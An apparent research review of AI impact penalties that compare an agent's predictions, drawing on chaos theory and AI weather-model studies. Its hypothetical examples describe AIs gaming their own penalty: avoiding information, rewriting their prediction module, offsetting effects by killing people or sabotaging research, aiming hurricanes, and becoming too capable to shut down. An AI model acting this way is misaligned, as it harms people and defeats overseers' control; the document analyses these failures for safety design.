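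Lorenz's 1969 work suggests a harder limit. Palmer contrasts it with Lorenz's better-known 1963 model, which has only three variables and which you can predict as far ahead as you like by making the initial error small enough. In the 1969 work, each refinement of the grid extends the forecast by less than the one before. A grid 1,024 times finer brings Palmer's seven-day forecast to within ten minutes of its 14-day limit, so all further refinements together can add no more than ten minutes.

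Palmer illustrates this with maggoty apples. Biting into an apple and finding half a maggot is unpleasant. Finding a quarter is worse, because you have eaten the other three quarters, and the smaller the piece, the worse it gets. But if you find no maggot, you may not have eaten any. Physicists call this a singular limit, meaning that what happens as a quantity approaches zero differs from what happens when it equals zero. In Lorenz's system, however small the initial error, the prediction horizon stays at about two weeks, and only an error of exactly zero might remove it.

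In such a world, even very good prediction would leave a gap between the two measures of impact. A sneeze's measured effect on next year's weather would be almost zero for every imperfect predictor, however good, and would reach its full value only for a perfect one. Nobody knows whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, have this property. According to Palmer, the question is related to one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's unsolved Millennium Prize problems.

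*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) cites several papers in which Shen and colleagues argue that the 1969 model illustrates chaos well but can't be used to find the limit of atmospheric predictability. The model leaves out dissipation and the processes by which temperature contrasts feed storms, an objection Lorenz later acknowledged. Shen also signed the letter in which Pielke and colleagues denied that a butterfly could cause a tornado. They don't dispute that the atmosphere is sensitive to its starting state, which they treat as a separate matter.

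Simulations with more realistic physics have extended the horizon only modestly. Vonich and Hakim cite a 2019 estimate that reducing today's initial errors tenfold would extend useful forecasts in the middle latitudes to about 15 days. Under the doubling rule, the same reduction would have extended them from the current ten days or so to 20. In experiments with a perfect model and almost identical starting states, errors stop growing after about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. Averaging many forecasts removes some of the random error and gives some skill up to about 23 days.

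In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), Selz and Craig describe why the returns from better prediction diminish. Tiny errors first grow in places with storm clouds and heavy rain, and scramble the cloud pattern within 6 to 12 hours. They then spread outwards, partly as waves in the air, and finally grow into errors in the weather systems. The initial errors in today's forecasts are so large that they skip the first two stages. Those stages dominate only when initial errors fall to about 10% of their present size. A predictor would thus get most of the benefit from the first tenfold reduction in initial errors, and much less from the next.

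### Tests with AI weather models

Since about 2022, researchers have trained neural networks to forecast the weather from decades of past data, without giving them the equations of physics. These models now match or beat conventional ones on many measures, which raises the question of whether they also extend the limit on how far ahead the weather can be forecast.

Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, ran the first test, using the model Pangu-Weather. They started several forecasts from states whose differences were a thousand times smaller than the usual uncertainty. These differences grew very quickly in a conventional model but slowly in Pangu-Weather, as if there were no limit to how far ahead one could predict. Palmer attributes this to the training data, which never show the butterfly effect because their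 small-scale errors are already about as large as they can get.

In a 2026 study, Selz and Craig repeated the experiment with six models, including newer versions with quite different designs. None reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically consistent way. Some showed no fast early growth. In others the growth came from numerical noise, and in some cases it disappeared when the same model ran on a different kind of processor. If a designer used one of these models to calculate an impact penalty, the penalty for a small action such as a sneeze could depend on the computer's hardware.

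Models designed to produce a range of forecasts do somewhat better. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, tested four of them, with 50 forecasts from each for the same five days in June 2021. In all four, the differences between forecasts gradually moved to larger scales, as they should, but the models reproduced the fast initial growth at small scales poorly. One of them, NeuralGCM-ENS, started with less than a tenth of the expected spread at a scale of about 400 kilometres and never reached the expected level. A model with too little spread is overconfident, so it tends to exaggerate the distance between two predicted distributions at that scale.

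*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that these models forecast well partly because they lack the butterfly effect. Their training data leave out the small, fast motions through which errors grow. The models learn the average influence of those motions on large weather systems without having to track them.

To test this, they trained twelve networks, which differed only in their training data, on a simplified atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. The networks trained on all the variables at the finest time step reproduced a butterfly-like growth of errors, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse than those of networks trained on the slow variables alone at longer intervals. The researchers then ran four official versions of Pangu-Weather, with time steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. With shorter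 steps, small differences grew faster, and the forecasts' useful range fell from 9.3 days to 2.0. They don't claim that the one-hour version shows the real butterfly effect, partly because it also produces small-scale variation that is barely present in its training data.

These results suggest that measured impact doesn't always grow with predictive skill. The inequality describes a predictor that learns more facts and uses them correctly, whereas the 24-hour version of Pangu-Weather predicts well by working with less detail. It is the most accurate version, and a small disturbance makes the least difference in it. An AI that improved in this way could become a better forecaster for years without penalizing sneezes more.

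Vonich and Hakim offer the strongest evidence that the two-week limit isn't final. Using GraphCast, another neural network, they searched for the starting state that would have best forecast the weather that actually followed. Across 732 starting times in 2020, the adjusted starting states reduced the error at ten days by 86% on average. In 61 cases adjusted using up to 32 days of later weather, forecasts stayed useful by a common standard for 27.5 days and retained some detectable skill until day 33.

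No forecaster could have found these starting states at the time, because the search uses the weather that followed. Vonich and Hakim present the result as proof that such states exist, and leave open whether anyone could identify them in advance. It's unclear how much the adjustments correct mistakes about the atmosphere and how much they compensate for GraphCast's flaws. When the researchers gave the same starting states to Pangu-Weather, the largest reduction in error was 21%, four days into the forecast. GraphCast is also one of the six models in which Selz and Craig found no realistic butterfly effect, so its long forecasts can't show that the real atmosphere lacks one.

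Even in GraphCast, forecasting further ahead required finer adjustments. With 32-bit numbers, Vonich and Hakim stopped at 14 days because rounding errors interfered. They needed 64-bit numbers to go further.

### Randomness that no information removes

So far, S could in principle include everything. But if some events are truly random, as quantum mechanics suggests on the usual reading, no prior information can predict them with certainty, and measured impact must stop growing earlier. A little randomness is enough in the hurricane model. If each of the million events has a one in 100,000 chance of going against the best possible prediction, p can never fall below 10⁻⁵ and the measured impact of a flip can never exceed 0.000000002, although comparing outcomes would still give 1. Christiano thought that realistic chaotic systems normally contain astronomical numbers of independent quantum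 events.

Heninger and Johnson argue in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that chaos limits what an AI can predict, however intelligent it is. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle guarantees some uncertainty at the scale of atoms, and chaos can amplify it until large-scale motion becomes unpredictable. As a rough calculation, if we knew a storm's position to within the width of an atom, and the error doubled every three days, that error would reach 1,000 kilometres after 53 doublings, or a little over five months. Small errors double much faster than that in practice, so the real limit would come sooner.

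How far ahead an agent can predict depends on what it is predicting. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) compares three games. People already play tic-tac-toe almost perfectly, and computers play chess far better than people do, but nobody could plan a pinball shot in which the ball bounces more than a few times before coming back. The paper puts the limit for detailed weather forecasts at about ten days. For the parts of brain activity that are chaotic, it estimates that even the most accurate possible copy of a brain would stop matching the original within about a second. The slow movement of rock inside the Earth may be chaotic only over 100,000 years or more, so chaos doesn't prevent predictions of it over a human lifetime.

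It is harder to tell how predictable effects are when they pass through people. AI Impacts considers a story in which an AI's remark slightly changes a person's tone of voice, starting a chain of events that ends with factories able to kill everyone. It dismisses the story as ridiculous because the plan would depend on something chaotic somewhere along the chain. wedrifid had earlier described a chain that seems much more robust, in which researchers ask an AI whether a certain computer program ever halts. The answer proves a theorem, which leads to a new understanding of physics and then to a new source of energy. An AI could foresee that outcome without predicting anyone's exact words, because many researchers following different paths would use the same theorem.

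The measured impact of that answer could grow a great deal as the AI learned more about science and people, long before it could predict a storm. The answer's chain has perhaps five links, whereas the hurricane depends on a million switches. If the AI is 90% sure of each link, it gives the whole chain a probability of about 59%.

An agent can also bring about results that it couldn't have predicted just by watching. One commenter on Heninger and Johnson's post pointed out that an expert pinball player keeps the ball in the parts of the table where the flippers can control it. AI Impacts notes that people have some control over the weather, for example by seeding clouds, but that steering it would require daily adjustments as new errors grew. If an AI corrected a hurricane's course every day, it could be confident that, months later, the storm would reach region 3, even without knowing its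 path in between, and a comparison of predictions would count that effect in full.

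## How would an agent behave under a penalty computed from its own predictions?

An agent that calculates its own impact penalty is penalized only for the effects it predicts. When it gets better at predicting, a different action may score best, even though its goal and the penalty formula haven't changed. This affects designers as soon as they choose μ, the weight of the penalty, because they test it on a system that will later predict better.

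### A weight that works only in testing

Suppose the AI that paints cars pink works on the coast with ten regions. Ordinary painting again scores 0.9, and steering the hurricane to region 3 before painting scores 1. The penalty is μ times the total variation between the forecasts of where the storm will land.

A weak predictor can't forecast how ordinary painting will disturb the storm, so painting gets an impact of 0 and steering gets 0.9. A strong predictor forecasts that the storm is heading for region 7 and that painting would send it to region 2, so both plans get an impact of 1.

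| Predictor and weight | Do nothing | Paint normally | Paint with a hurricane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, μ = 0.5 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.55 |
| Weak, μ = 5 | 0 | 0.9 | −3.5 |
| Strong, μ = 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Strong, μ = 5 | 0 | −4.1 | −4 |

Both weights pass a test on the weak predictor, as would any weight above about 0.11. With the strong predictor, the AI steers the hurricane if μ is 0.5 and does nothing if μ is 5. No other weight helps, because the two plans now carry the same penalty, as they do from the start when a penalty compares outcomes. Here the problem appears only after the tests. (It doesn't appear every time. Painting happens to leave the storm in its original region one time in ten, and sometimes the storm was going to region 3 anyway. Both plans move the storm in 81% of cases.)

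Arbital describes a similar failure as a "treacherous context change". During training, an AI may have a small model of the world in which its actions affect few things, so the penalty seems to work. Later it adopts a model in which every action affects everything, and the penalty no longer influences its choices. By then the AI may be too intelligent for anyone to shut down.

A more intelligent AI may also consider very unlikely scenarios with enormous effects. If the penalty is the earth mover's distance measured in lives, a one in a trillion chance of changing 10²⁰ future lives adds 100 million to it. Once the AI has imagined such a scenario, it may stop working normally and do little except try to make the scenario less likely. Total variation avoids this problem because it would rise by only one part in a trillion, but it has the drawback of capping the penalty.

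Designers could readjust μ whenever the AI improves, but each adjustment might skip the safe range. Armstrong and Levinstein saw the same danger in lowering μ step by step.

Armstrong and Levinstein also explain why a safe range for μ may not exist. If people can see that the AI has done something, they will report it and comment on it, which might affect economic policy, philosophy and the future of AI. An AI that can predict these reactions would count them as part of the impact of any action it took, so it would have to choose between doing nothing and having a large impact. A weaker AI that didn't foresee the news coverage could still have a safe range.

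Lindner and colleagues likewise expect agents to be drawn more strongly towards inaction if they can predict detailed consequences, for example with a powerful physics engine. They distinguish typical actions, such as moving around, from atypical ones, such as firing an onboard weapon. A heavy penalty does little damage to the agent's usefulness if the world is highly sensitive only to the atypical actions, but it becomes a problem when the agent can foresee large effects from moving around.

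### When would an agent prefer not to know?

If knowledge can cause every useful action to be heavily penalized, an agent might do better without it. That would be strange, because people normally assume that free information can't hurt a rational decision-maker.

The statistician I. J. Good proved a version of this in 1967. As Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, explains, Good considered an agent that maximizes expected utility and can make a free observation before it acts. For each action j and each possible result k of the observation, let f(j, k) be the probability of k times the expected utility of j given k. Then

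Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k)

An agent that looks before acting can pick the best action for what it sees. It could still pick the same action every time, as it would have to without looking, so looking can't lower its expected utility. Frank Ramsey had proved a similar result in an unpublished note, and Torsell finds another forerunner in a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

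The proof requires an action's value before the observation to equal its average value afterwards. Expected utility has this property, but a penalty that compares predictions generally doesn't. If extra information reveals effects that previously cancelled out, the average measured impact of a fixed action rises. The following argument applies this to impact penalties and is derived from the formulas rather than taken from a published theorem.

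Suppose the painting AI can only paint normally or do nothing, and μ is 5. Without a weather report, painting has no measured impact, so the AI expects a score of 0.9. A free report would reveal exactly where the storm will go with and without the painting. One time in ten, painting doesn't move the storm and still scores 0.9. In the other nine, painting scores −4.1, so the AI does nothing and scores 0. Its expected score with the report is 0.09, a tenth of what it would get without one.

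Whether the AI therefore avoids the report depends on when it calculates the penalty. If it calculates the penalty once, for a whole plan, it can choose the plan "read the report, then paint whatever it says". Under that plan each region has a one-in-ten chance of being hit, the same as if the AI did nothing, so the penalty is 0. But this only works if the AI sticks to the plan after reading the report.

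If the AI recalculates the penalty after reading and cares about its future scores, it has a reason not to read. This is true even when μ = 0.5, where it would paint regardless. Painting would then score 0.9 one time in ten and 0.4 otherwise, averaging 0.45.

In an intermediate case, the AI judges the future by its present forecasts but knows that it will recalculate later. At μ = 0.5 it has no reason to avoid the report, since it will paint anyway. At μ = 5 it knows that reading the report will usually stop it from painting. By its present forecasts, stopping would leave the task undone without reducing its impact, so it doesn't read the report.

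*Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information* (Wakker, 1988) shows that this kind of conflict is quite general. Under expected-utility theory's independence condition, if you prefer lottery B to lottery A, you should also prefer a gamble that gives you B with some probability and C otherwise to the same gamble with A in place of B. Wakker proves that, given the theory's other standard assumptions, anyone who violates this condition will sometimes refuse free information. Such a person can foresee making a later choice that they now reject, and cannot commit to a different one.

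An impact penalty can violate the independence axiom. Suppose a storm is equally likely to hit the east or the west of an island if the AI does nothing. Sending it east for certain gives a total variation distance of 0.5 from this baseline, and so does sending it west. Tossing a coin to choose between them gives 0. The AI is indifferent between east and west but prefers the coin toss to either, which no expected-utility maximizer could do. It would also prefer to let a machine toss the coin and steer the storm without telling the AI the result.

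Schlee (1991), in *The Value of Perfect Information in Nonlinear Utility Theory*, reports two replies to Wakker. The economist Mark Machina argued that an agent that violates independence needn't refuse information if its later choices can take into account what might have happened but didn't. This is much like sticking to the plan to paint regardless of the report. Schlee himself shows that, under a weak dominance axiom, *perfect* information never hurts, even for an agent that violates independence. But he assumes that the value of a result doesn't depend on the lottery that produced it.

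The weather report gives perfect information and still leaves the AI worse off, because the penalty breaks that assumption. A storm in region 2 incurs no penalty if it was already heading there, but a penalty of μ if it was heading for region 7. If the designer instead froze the baseline forecast at one in ten for every region, the AI would read the report, assign an impact of 0.9 to both painting and doing nothing, and paint. Freezing the baseline removes the motive to avoid the report, but it also penalizes the AI for knowing where a storm will land, even if the AI does nothing.

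Often the AI has no reason to stay ignorant. Suppose drilling the hole in the street, with its 30% chance of a gas explosion, is worth 0.5, and μ is 1. Without a survey, drilling scores 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. If the AI can survey first without lowering its score, it drills when there is no pipe and does nothing when there is one, for an average of 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. The survey raises the score by helping the AI avoid the pipe. It doesn't uncover effects that had cancelled out, because drilling can only make an explosion more likely.

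The same goes for a chemical that might be poisonous, if the AI uses the earth mover's distance in deaths. A 10% chance of killing a thousand people counts as 100 deaths before a toxicity test and as either 1,000 or 0 afterwards, for an expected count that is still 100. The AI has good reason to run the test. It would have a reason to avoid the test only if the chemical might also save lives, and the expected deaths and lives saved cancelled out in its forecast.

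Even then, the agent has a reason to avoid information only if ignorance benefits it. In the example of the drug that reverses every patient's fate, a genetic test would reveal large, hidden effects. But an AI rewarded for survival loses nothing by running the test, since it can always leave patients untreated, and half of them survive with or without the drug. The painting AI avoids the weather report because it is about to take an action that earns reward, and the report would increase the penalty for that action.

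### Changing the module that makes the predictions

An agent that can rewrite itself could go further than leaving a report unread, by changing how it makes predictions. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that the AI calculates the penalty, R, with its own probability module, P′. Changing P′ therefore changes the penalty. A module that gave the same forecast for every action would make every penalty zero.

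One argument is that an AI committed to low impact will want its future versions to be at least as committed. This works if the AI uses its present prediction module to judge any change to that module. Suppose it considers installing a module that can't connect its actions with hurricanes. The present module predicts that the modified AI would steer a hurricane, which is a large impact, so the modification gets a large penalty.

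The reply fails if the AI instead tries to minimize whatever number its penalty calculation will produce later, because installing the bad module would then help it do so. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore want the designer to define P′ abstractly, and not as something equivalent to "the output of that box over there", since an AI can physically alter a box. They don't find their own reply fully reassuring, because it may be unclear how an agent formally defines P′, and some of the processing may happen outside P′. For example, if the definition of R is sloppy, the AI could leave P′ alone and change how it processes the data before they reach P′.

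They also see a deeper problem. R isn't a utility function, and an agent whose goal isn't a utility function will tend to change that goal if it can. Arbital identifies no obvious obstacle to a low-impact AI building low-impact successors when low impact is part of a utility function over outcomes, apart from a puzzle about two AIs that back each other up. This reassurance doesn't extend to a penalty that compares predictions. Such a penalty isn't a utility function over outcomes, because it can't be calculated from the final outcome without also knowing what the AI expected to happen with and without its action. In the 2012 discussion of Armstrong's proposal, Christiano defended defining the penalty by the AI's beliefs, but he conceded that this raised huge problems about access to those beliefs and the stability of the resulting system.

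The AI may also change the module without trying to cheat. Lindner and colleagues note that an advanced AI may predict better if it changes how it represents the world. The designer then no longer controls how coarse the description is. Total variation can fall if the AI merges variables, and the maximum over cells can fall if it splits them more finely. The commitment to low impact only partly protects against this, because the present module has to predict that the new description would lead to more harmful behaviour, and the AI may adopt the new description precisely because it captures things that the present one can't.

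### Putting the hurricane back

In Yudkowsky's story about the sneeze that saves Florida from a hurricane, the AI works in a sealed box. When it realizes what its answer has done, it breaks out and destroys Florida in the way that most resembles a hurricane.

This is offsetting, which means taking further action to cancel an effect so that the penalty falls. Florida was certain to be destroyed without the AI's answer and is certain to survive after the sneeze, so the total variation distance between the two forecasts is 1. Destroying Florida returns the forecast to the baseline. This is the best plan only if the AI foresees what the sneeze does, can act afterwards, and expects the fake hurricane to have a smaller measured impact than an intact Florida.

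Christiano replies by questioning whether the AI can foresee the sneeze's effects. If the sneeze doesn't change the AI's forecast, the AI sees no effect to cancel. That is a good answer for sneezes, which involve an enormous number of uncertain inputs.

That answer doesn't work for wedrifid's oracle, which can foresee that its reply will lead to a new energy technology. The oracle can also predict the effects of refusing to answer, which might be even worse, because the researchers would learn from a refusal how significant the answer is. Yudkowsky congratulated wedrifid and offered a smaller example, in which a researcher ends a relationship because of the AI's answer and the AI goes to extreme lengths to get the couple back together.

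A made-up example shows how foresight gives the agent a motive to offset. Suppose answering is worth 1, μ is 1, and five links connect the answer to the new technology, which won't appear without the answer. Suppose also that sabotaging the research would prevent the technology but leave other traces, and that answering and then sabotaging has a total measured impact of 0.1.

| What the AI foresees | Impact of answering alone | Best plan | Impact of best plan |
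|---|---|---|---|
| Each link with 50% confidence | 0.03 | Answer | 0.03 |
| Each link with 90% confidence, but no way to stop the technology | 0.59 | Answer | 0.59 |
| Each link with 90% confidence, and how to sabotage the research | 0.59 | Answer, then sabotage | 0.10 |

Sabotage wouldn't be worthwhile at 50% confidence, even if the AI knew how to do it, but at 90% it raises the AI's score from 0.41 to 0.90. The measured impact of answering never falls as the AI learns more, but the measured impact of its *plan* rises to 0.59 and then drops to 0.10. Someone who watched only the penalty might conclude from the last row that the AI had become more careful.

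This doesn't contradict the rule that extra information never lowers the average measured impact of a fixed action. Write D(a | S) for the measured impact of plan a once the AI knows S. Then

E_S[ minₐ D(a | S) ] ≤ minₐ E_S[ D(a | S) ]

An AI that can choose a different plan for each S does at least as well, on average, as one that must always use the same plan. The reasoning is the same as in Good's theorem, applied to minimizing the penalty. Information raises each plan's penalty on average but also helps the AI find a plan with an unusually low penalty, and either effect can be larger.

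The plan with the lowest penalty may be harmless. Suppose the painting AI can start at any of fifty different times, each of which would send the storm to an independently random region. If it can predict the storm exactly, it can look for a starting time that sends the storm where it would have gone anyway. The chance that none of the fifty does so is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. The lowest impact it can achieve while painting is then about 0.005 on average, compared with 0.9 if it had only one starting time. It also has little reason now to avoid the weather report, since it expects a score of almost 0.9 after reading it.

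### Which effects should the agent cancel?

A well-chosen starting time and a fake hurricane lower the penalty in the same way, by bringing the forecast close to the baseline. Arbital gives the example of an AI that cures cancer and then keeps the world's yearly number of deaths constant. If the cure saves 100,000 people a year, the earth mover's distance from the baseline is 100,000 deaths, and it falls to 0 if the AI kills 100,000 others. Even a separate forecast for each named person may not reveal the killings, if the AI chooses its victims so that everyone's risk of death returns to what it was before the cure.

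Lindner and colleagues explain when people would want offsetting. An agent that goes shopping has to open the front door. If it leaves the door open, the wind may knock over a vase, so it should close the door. Opening the door was only a means to the task. By contrast, an agent that rescues a vase from a conveyor belt shouldn't put it back afterwards, because the vase's survival was the reason for the task. Designers seldom reward every good consequence of a task, so the penalty can give the agent a reason to undo the ones they didn't reward.

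The experiments in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* produced the conveyor-belt behaviour when the baseline was inaction from the beginning and taking the vase off the belt carried a penalty. The stepwise inaction baseline removes the incentive for this behaviour by penalizing each change only once, when it happens. It would also protect Florida, because the new baseline after the sneeze is a world in which Florida survives, so destroying it would count as a large impact.

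But comparing only the present state with that baseline misses delayed effects, so the designer has to add a forecast of what each action will lead to. The agent is then penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, and closing the door later doesn't reduce that penalty. The oracle would likewise be penalized for the new technology when it answers. If μ is high enough, it will stay silent. Alternatively, it might start the sabotage in the same step as the answer, for instance by releasing a program that acts later on its own. The forecast for that step would then include both the effect and its cancellation.

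Another proposal keeps the inaction baseline and rewards the agent in every state where the task is complete, so it loses reward if it undoes the task. Lindner and colleagues object that the reward may also make the agent ignore the side effects of those states, that some tasks have no end point, and that an agent that keeps earning reward has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off. They consider offsetting an unsolved problem.

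An agent can also lower its measured impact by changing the baseline. In the puzzle about two AIs, each will do the whole task if the other fails, so each predicts nearly the same future whether or not it acts. A backup that is 99% reliable reduces an effect's total variation from 1 to 0.01. Arbital describes an AI that builds such a backup in one round of work and then calculates that it has almost no impact in the next. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest making each AI indifferent to the others' existence and outputs, but they call this a patch, not a guarantee against other problems.

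For an AI that only answers questions, they propose exempting the answer from the penalty. If O is the AI's message, the penalty becomes

R = max |P(V | X, O) − P(V | ¬X, O)|

where V again stands for the chosen variables. A second system sends a random message when the AI is off, so that every message has some chance of appearing without it. In wedrifid's example, the AI compares a world where it said yes with one where the random system happened to say yes. The researchers prove the theorem and develop the technology in both, so sabotaging them would raise the penalty. But the penalty no longer restrains what the message itself does, and Armstrong and Levinstein warn that it could still be very dangerous.

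In reply to wedrifid, Christiano proposed counting only effects outside the box during the next hour and letting people read the answer after that. This also removes the AI's reason to prevent the new technology, which would arrive too late to count. But it too leaves the AI able to choose a harmful answer, and Christiano was very sceptical that anyone could prevent that. His proposal also doesn't help with an AI that has to work in the world for months, because designers want that AI's penalty to count the later effects that the AI can foresee and cancel.

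## Whose predictions should the penalty use?

When an AI supplies its own forecasts, the penalty for an action changes as the AI learns, and the AI may be able to bias it. Designers could take the forecasts from another source. Ideally, chaotic effects would cancel out in the forecasts, the penalty for an action would stay the same however skilled the AI became, and the AI couldn't influence the forecasts. Every proposal so far fails to meet at least one of these requirements.

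### The agent's beliefs when it decides

In the 2012 discussion of Armstrong's proposal, Christiano defined the penalty in terms of the AI's beliefs when it decides what to do. Under this definition, chaotic effects cancel out only until the AI can predict them. The AI can also influence the forecasts by avoiding information or altering the module that makes them.

But only this choice makes the penalty cover everything the agent could be planning, as long as the penalty's variables record it. The total variation between two forecasts is the largest difference in average score across all goals that score outcomes from 0 to 1 using only those variables. If the agent's forecasts with and without an action are only 0.01 apart, it can't expect the action to raise the probability of a takeover, or of anything else the variables record, by more than 0.01. The agent could still cause a disaster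 by accident.

This guarantee requires the penalty to use the same beliefs that the agent plans with. If designers train an AI to report its forecasts, and the reports differ from the forecasts that guide its plans, the penalty relies on a separate predictor, even if the designers don't know it. Christiano knew that defining a penalty by an AI's beliefs was difficult, and he wasn't sure whether the difficulties were fatal. He thought they at least limited where the proposal would apply, perhaps so much that it would be no help.

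### An ideal predictor that the agent has to estimate

To define impact by detectability, Armstrong and Levinstein rely on P, a version of the agent's probability module P′ with unlimited computing power. Let b be background information from before the AI's activation, and let g be an event in some slice of the future, perhaps fifty years later. The penalty is

R = E′( |P(g | X, b) − P(g | ¬X, b)| )

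where X again means that the AI turns on, and E′ is an average calculated with P′. The agent doesn't know what P would conclude, so it averages over the possibilities. A low-impact AI would keep R at 0.

The formula takes the difference before the average, which matters for chaotic effects. Suppose b is so detailed that P could predict which of the ten coastal regions the storm will hit, with and without the sneeze. The agent can't predict this, so its forecast for region 3 is one in ten in both cases. But it knows that P would give region 3 a probability of either 0 or 1 in each case, and that the two probabilities would differ if exactly one of the two storms hit region 3. The chance of that is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, so R is 0.18 for this event. Adding up the ten regions and halving the total gives 0.9, the same as comparing outcomes. Chaotic effects therefore cancel only if b leaves P itself uncertain.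 With today's weather data as b, P would still be very uncertain about next year's storms, but only because of missing data, not a lack of computing power.

In return, the score becomes more stable. For a fixed plan and a fixed b, P gives a definite number, though the agent doesn't know it. The agent's estimate of that number may rise or fall as it improves, but a consistent agent can't expect in advance that it will rise. This follows from Armstrong and Levinstein's formula, although they don't draw the conclusion themselves. The AI that paints cars would also have no reason to avoid the weather report. The report isn't part of b, so painting regardless of the forecast gets the same penalty as before. If the AI read the report to send the storm to region 3, P's evaluation would include that, because it covers everything the AI would do once it was on.

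P exists only as a definition, so the agent can't tamper with it, but it can still tamper with the module that estimates P. The estimate may also be poor, because the agent has to judge what a much better reasoner would conclude without being able to reason that well itself. Armstrong and Levinstein assume that P′ can assign probabilities to statements about P and about its own outputs, and cite a 2013 draft on probabilistic logic by Christiano, Yudkowsky and two colleagues.

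Their penalty based on a large collection of utility functions deals with information in another way:

R = max |E(u′ | S, X) − E(u′ | S, ¬X)|

The maximum covers every function u′ in the collection and every set S of facts from a long list. The penalty is therefore calculated with whatever knowledge makes the AI's presence matter most. In the hurricane example, the outcome depends on a million yes-or-no events, one of which the AI controls. If the list includes the other 999,999 events, some S contains them all, and the measured impact of the AI's flip is 1. The designer has to keep such facts off the list for chaotic effects to cancel. Armstrong and Levinstein also suggest that the AI, or another superintelligence, could choose a class of utility functions likely to include what people value. If the AI made that choice, it would have more influence over its own penalty.

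### How much evidence would reveal the AI?

Since an unbounded predictor that saw the whole future slice might always detect the AI, Armstrong and Levinstein also ask how much of the slice it would need to see. Let gᵖ be a random sample containing a proportion ρ of all the data. R is the smallest ρ for which

E′[ P(gᵖ | X, b) / P(gᵖ | ¬X, b) ] > 10

or for which the average of the inverse ratio is above 10. The number 10 is arbitrary. An AI that reorganizes the world leaves traces everywhere, so a small sample would reveal it, but an AI that does little would show up only in a large one.

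Suppose the slice contains a million independent yes-or-no records, such as whether a thermometer reading was above its usual midpoint. Without the AI, each record has a 50% chance of being a yes. If the AI raises this chance by e, each extra record in the sample multiplies the average ratio by 1 + 4e².

| Rise in the chance of a yes | Records needed | Proportion ρ | 1/ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | 576,000 | 0.58 | 1.7 |
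| 1 percentage point | 5,758 | 0.0058 | 174 |
| 10 percentage points | 59 | 0.000059 | 17,000 |

In the third column, R is largest for the AI that is hardest to detect, so an AI that maximized u − μR would gain by being easier to detect. To fix this, the designer would have to subtract something that grows as ρ shrinks, such as 1/ρ. An AI that raised each chance by only 0.01 percentage points would escape detection even with all million records, so the designer would also need a rule for that case.

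Sampling probably helps chaotic effects cancel. To trace a storm back to a sneeze, an observer needs an extremely precise description of the whole atmosphere, and a sample missing half the data doesn't provide one. A pattern that repeats across many records, such as a slight warming everywhere, is still detectable in the sample.

### What else does the activation signal reveal?

Both these measures compare the world given X with the world given ¬X. One published criticism is that learning X gives the predictor evidence about the kind of world in which the signal would get through, as well as about the AI's actions.

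Suppose the AI turns on if a photon passes through a half-silvered mirror. On some interpretations of quantum mechanics, hidden variables determine whether it passes, and these could also affect other things. A predictor that is unsure about the laws of physics has a similar problem. If it gives a 0.5% probability to a theory on which the photon always passes, and otherwise expects the photon to pass half the time, then the theory's probability rises to about 1% given X and drops to 0 given ¬X. The two forecasts can then differ by about 0.01 on anything the theories disagree about, before the AI has done anything.

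Armstrong and Levinstein use ordinary conditional probability for simplicity, but note that counterfactual suppositions may be better for someone who cares about the AI's causal effects and not about what its activation reveals. A counterfactual that holds the laws of physics fixed and changes only the signal would remove the 0.01.

Writing the laws of physics into both X and ¬X would also remove it, but that could be dangerous because current theories are incomplete. The AI might discover a better theory and invent a device that destroys the world under that theory but does nothing under the laws written into X and ¬X. The penalty for building the device would be zero, even though the AI had predicted the destruction.

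The same criticism applies to what people do after a failed activation. If they start an identical AI, the two worlds will be nearly the same whatever the AI does. If they start a different AI with the same kind of penalty, all such AIs might end up destroying the world, because each would be comparing its own destroyed world with another destroyed world and would find little difference. If they use some other safety method and it works, they didn't need the low-impact AI. If it fails, the baseline is a disaster, and the AI can cause a similar one with little penalty.

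Waiting before starting the replacement doesn't necessarily help. If the replacement would start three months later, each AI could build a device set to go off after four months, and the world would end on the same day in either case. The penalty wouldn't discourage AIs from coordinating on such a plan, though the criticism doesn't show that they would.

### A fixed predictor kept apart from the agent

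Designers could instead freeze a forecasting model before they turn the AI on, and use it to score every plan. If the model's uncertainty is realistic, the effects of a sneeze cancel out in its predictions, however much the AI learns. The AI also can't lower its penalty by avoiding information, because the penalty doesn't depend on what the AI knows.

The drawback is that the penalty misses harms only the AI can foresee. Suppose again that the painting AI can start at any of fifty times, each of which sends the hurricane to an independently random region. An AI that can predict the storm has a 99.5% chance of finding a starting time that sends it to region 3. The frozen model gives every region a one in ten chance whatever the starting time, so the AI can aim the hurricane with a penalty of 0. If the penalty used the AI's own forecasts, sending the storm to region 3 would have an average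 impact of 0.9.

Taylor and colleagues say that a safety method is unsatisfactory in the long term if it depends on the system not knowing a fact it could discover. The frozen model prevents steering only while the AI doesn't know how starting times affect storms. A penalty based on the AI's own beliefs also fails this standard, because once the AI knows where storms will go, the penalty can stop it from painting at all.

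A frozen model doesn't fully protect the score from the agent's skill either. Suppose every available plan has a true impact of 10, and the model's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2. If the agent picks the plan with the lowest estimate, that estimate averages about 6.9 when it compares ten plans, 3.5 with a thousand, and 0.3 with a million. The model hasn't changed, but an agent that searches more plans tends to find larger underestimates.

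Designers could update the model as the AI improves, but then the penalty for ordinary actions might grow again. They could also calculate one penalty with the frozen model and another with the AI's own beliefs, and apply the larger. This would penalize any effect that either one predicts. But the penalty for painting would still rise as the AI learned about storms, as it would if designers used only the AI's beliefs.

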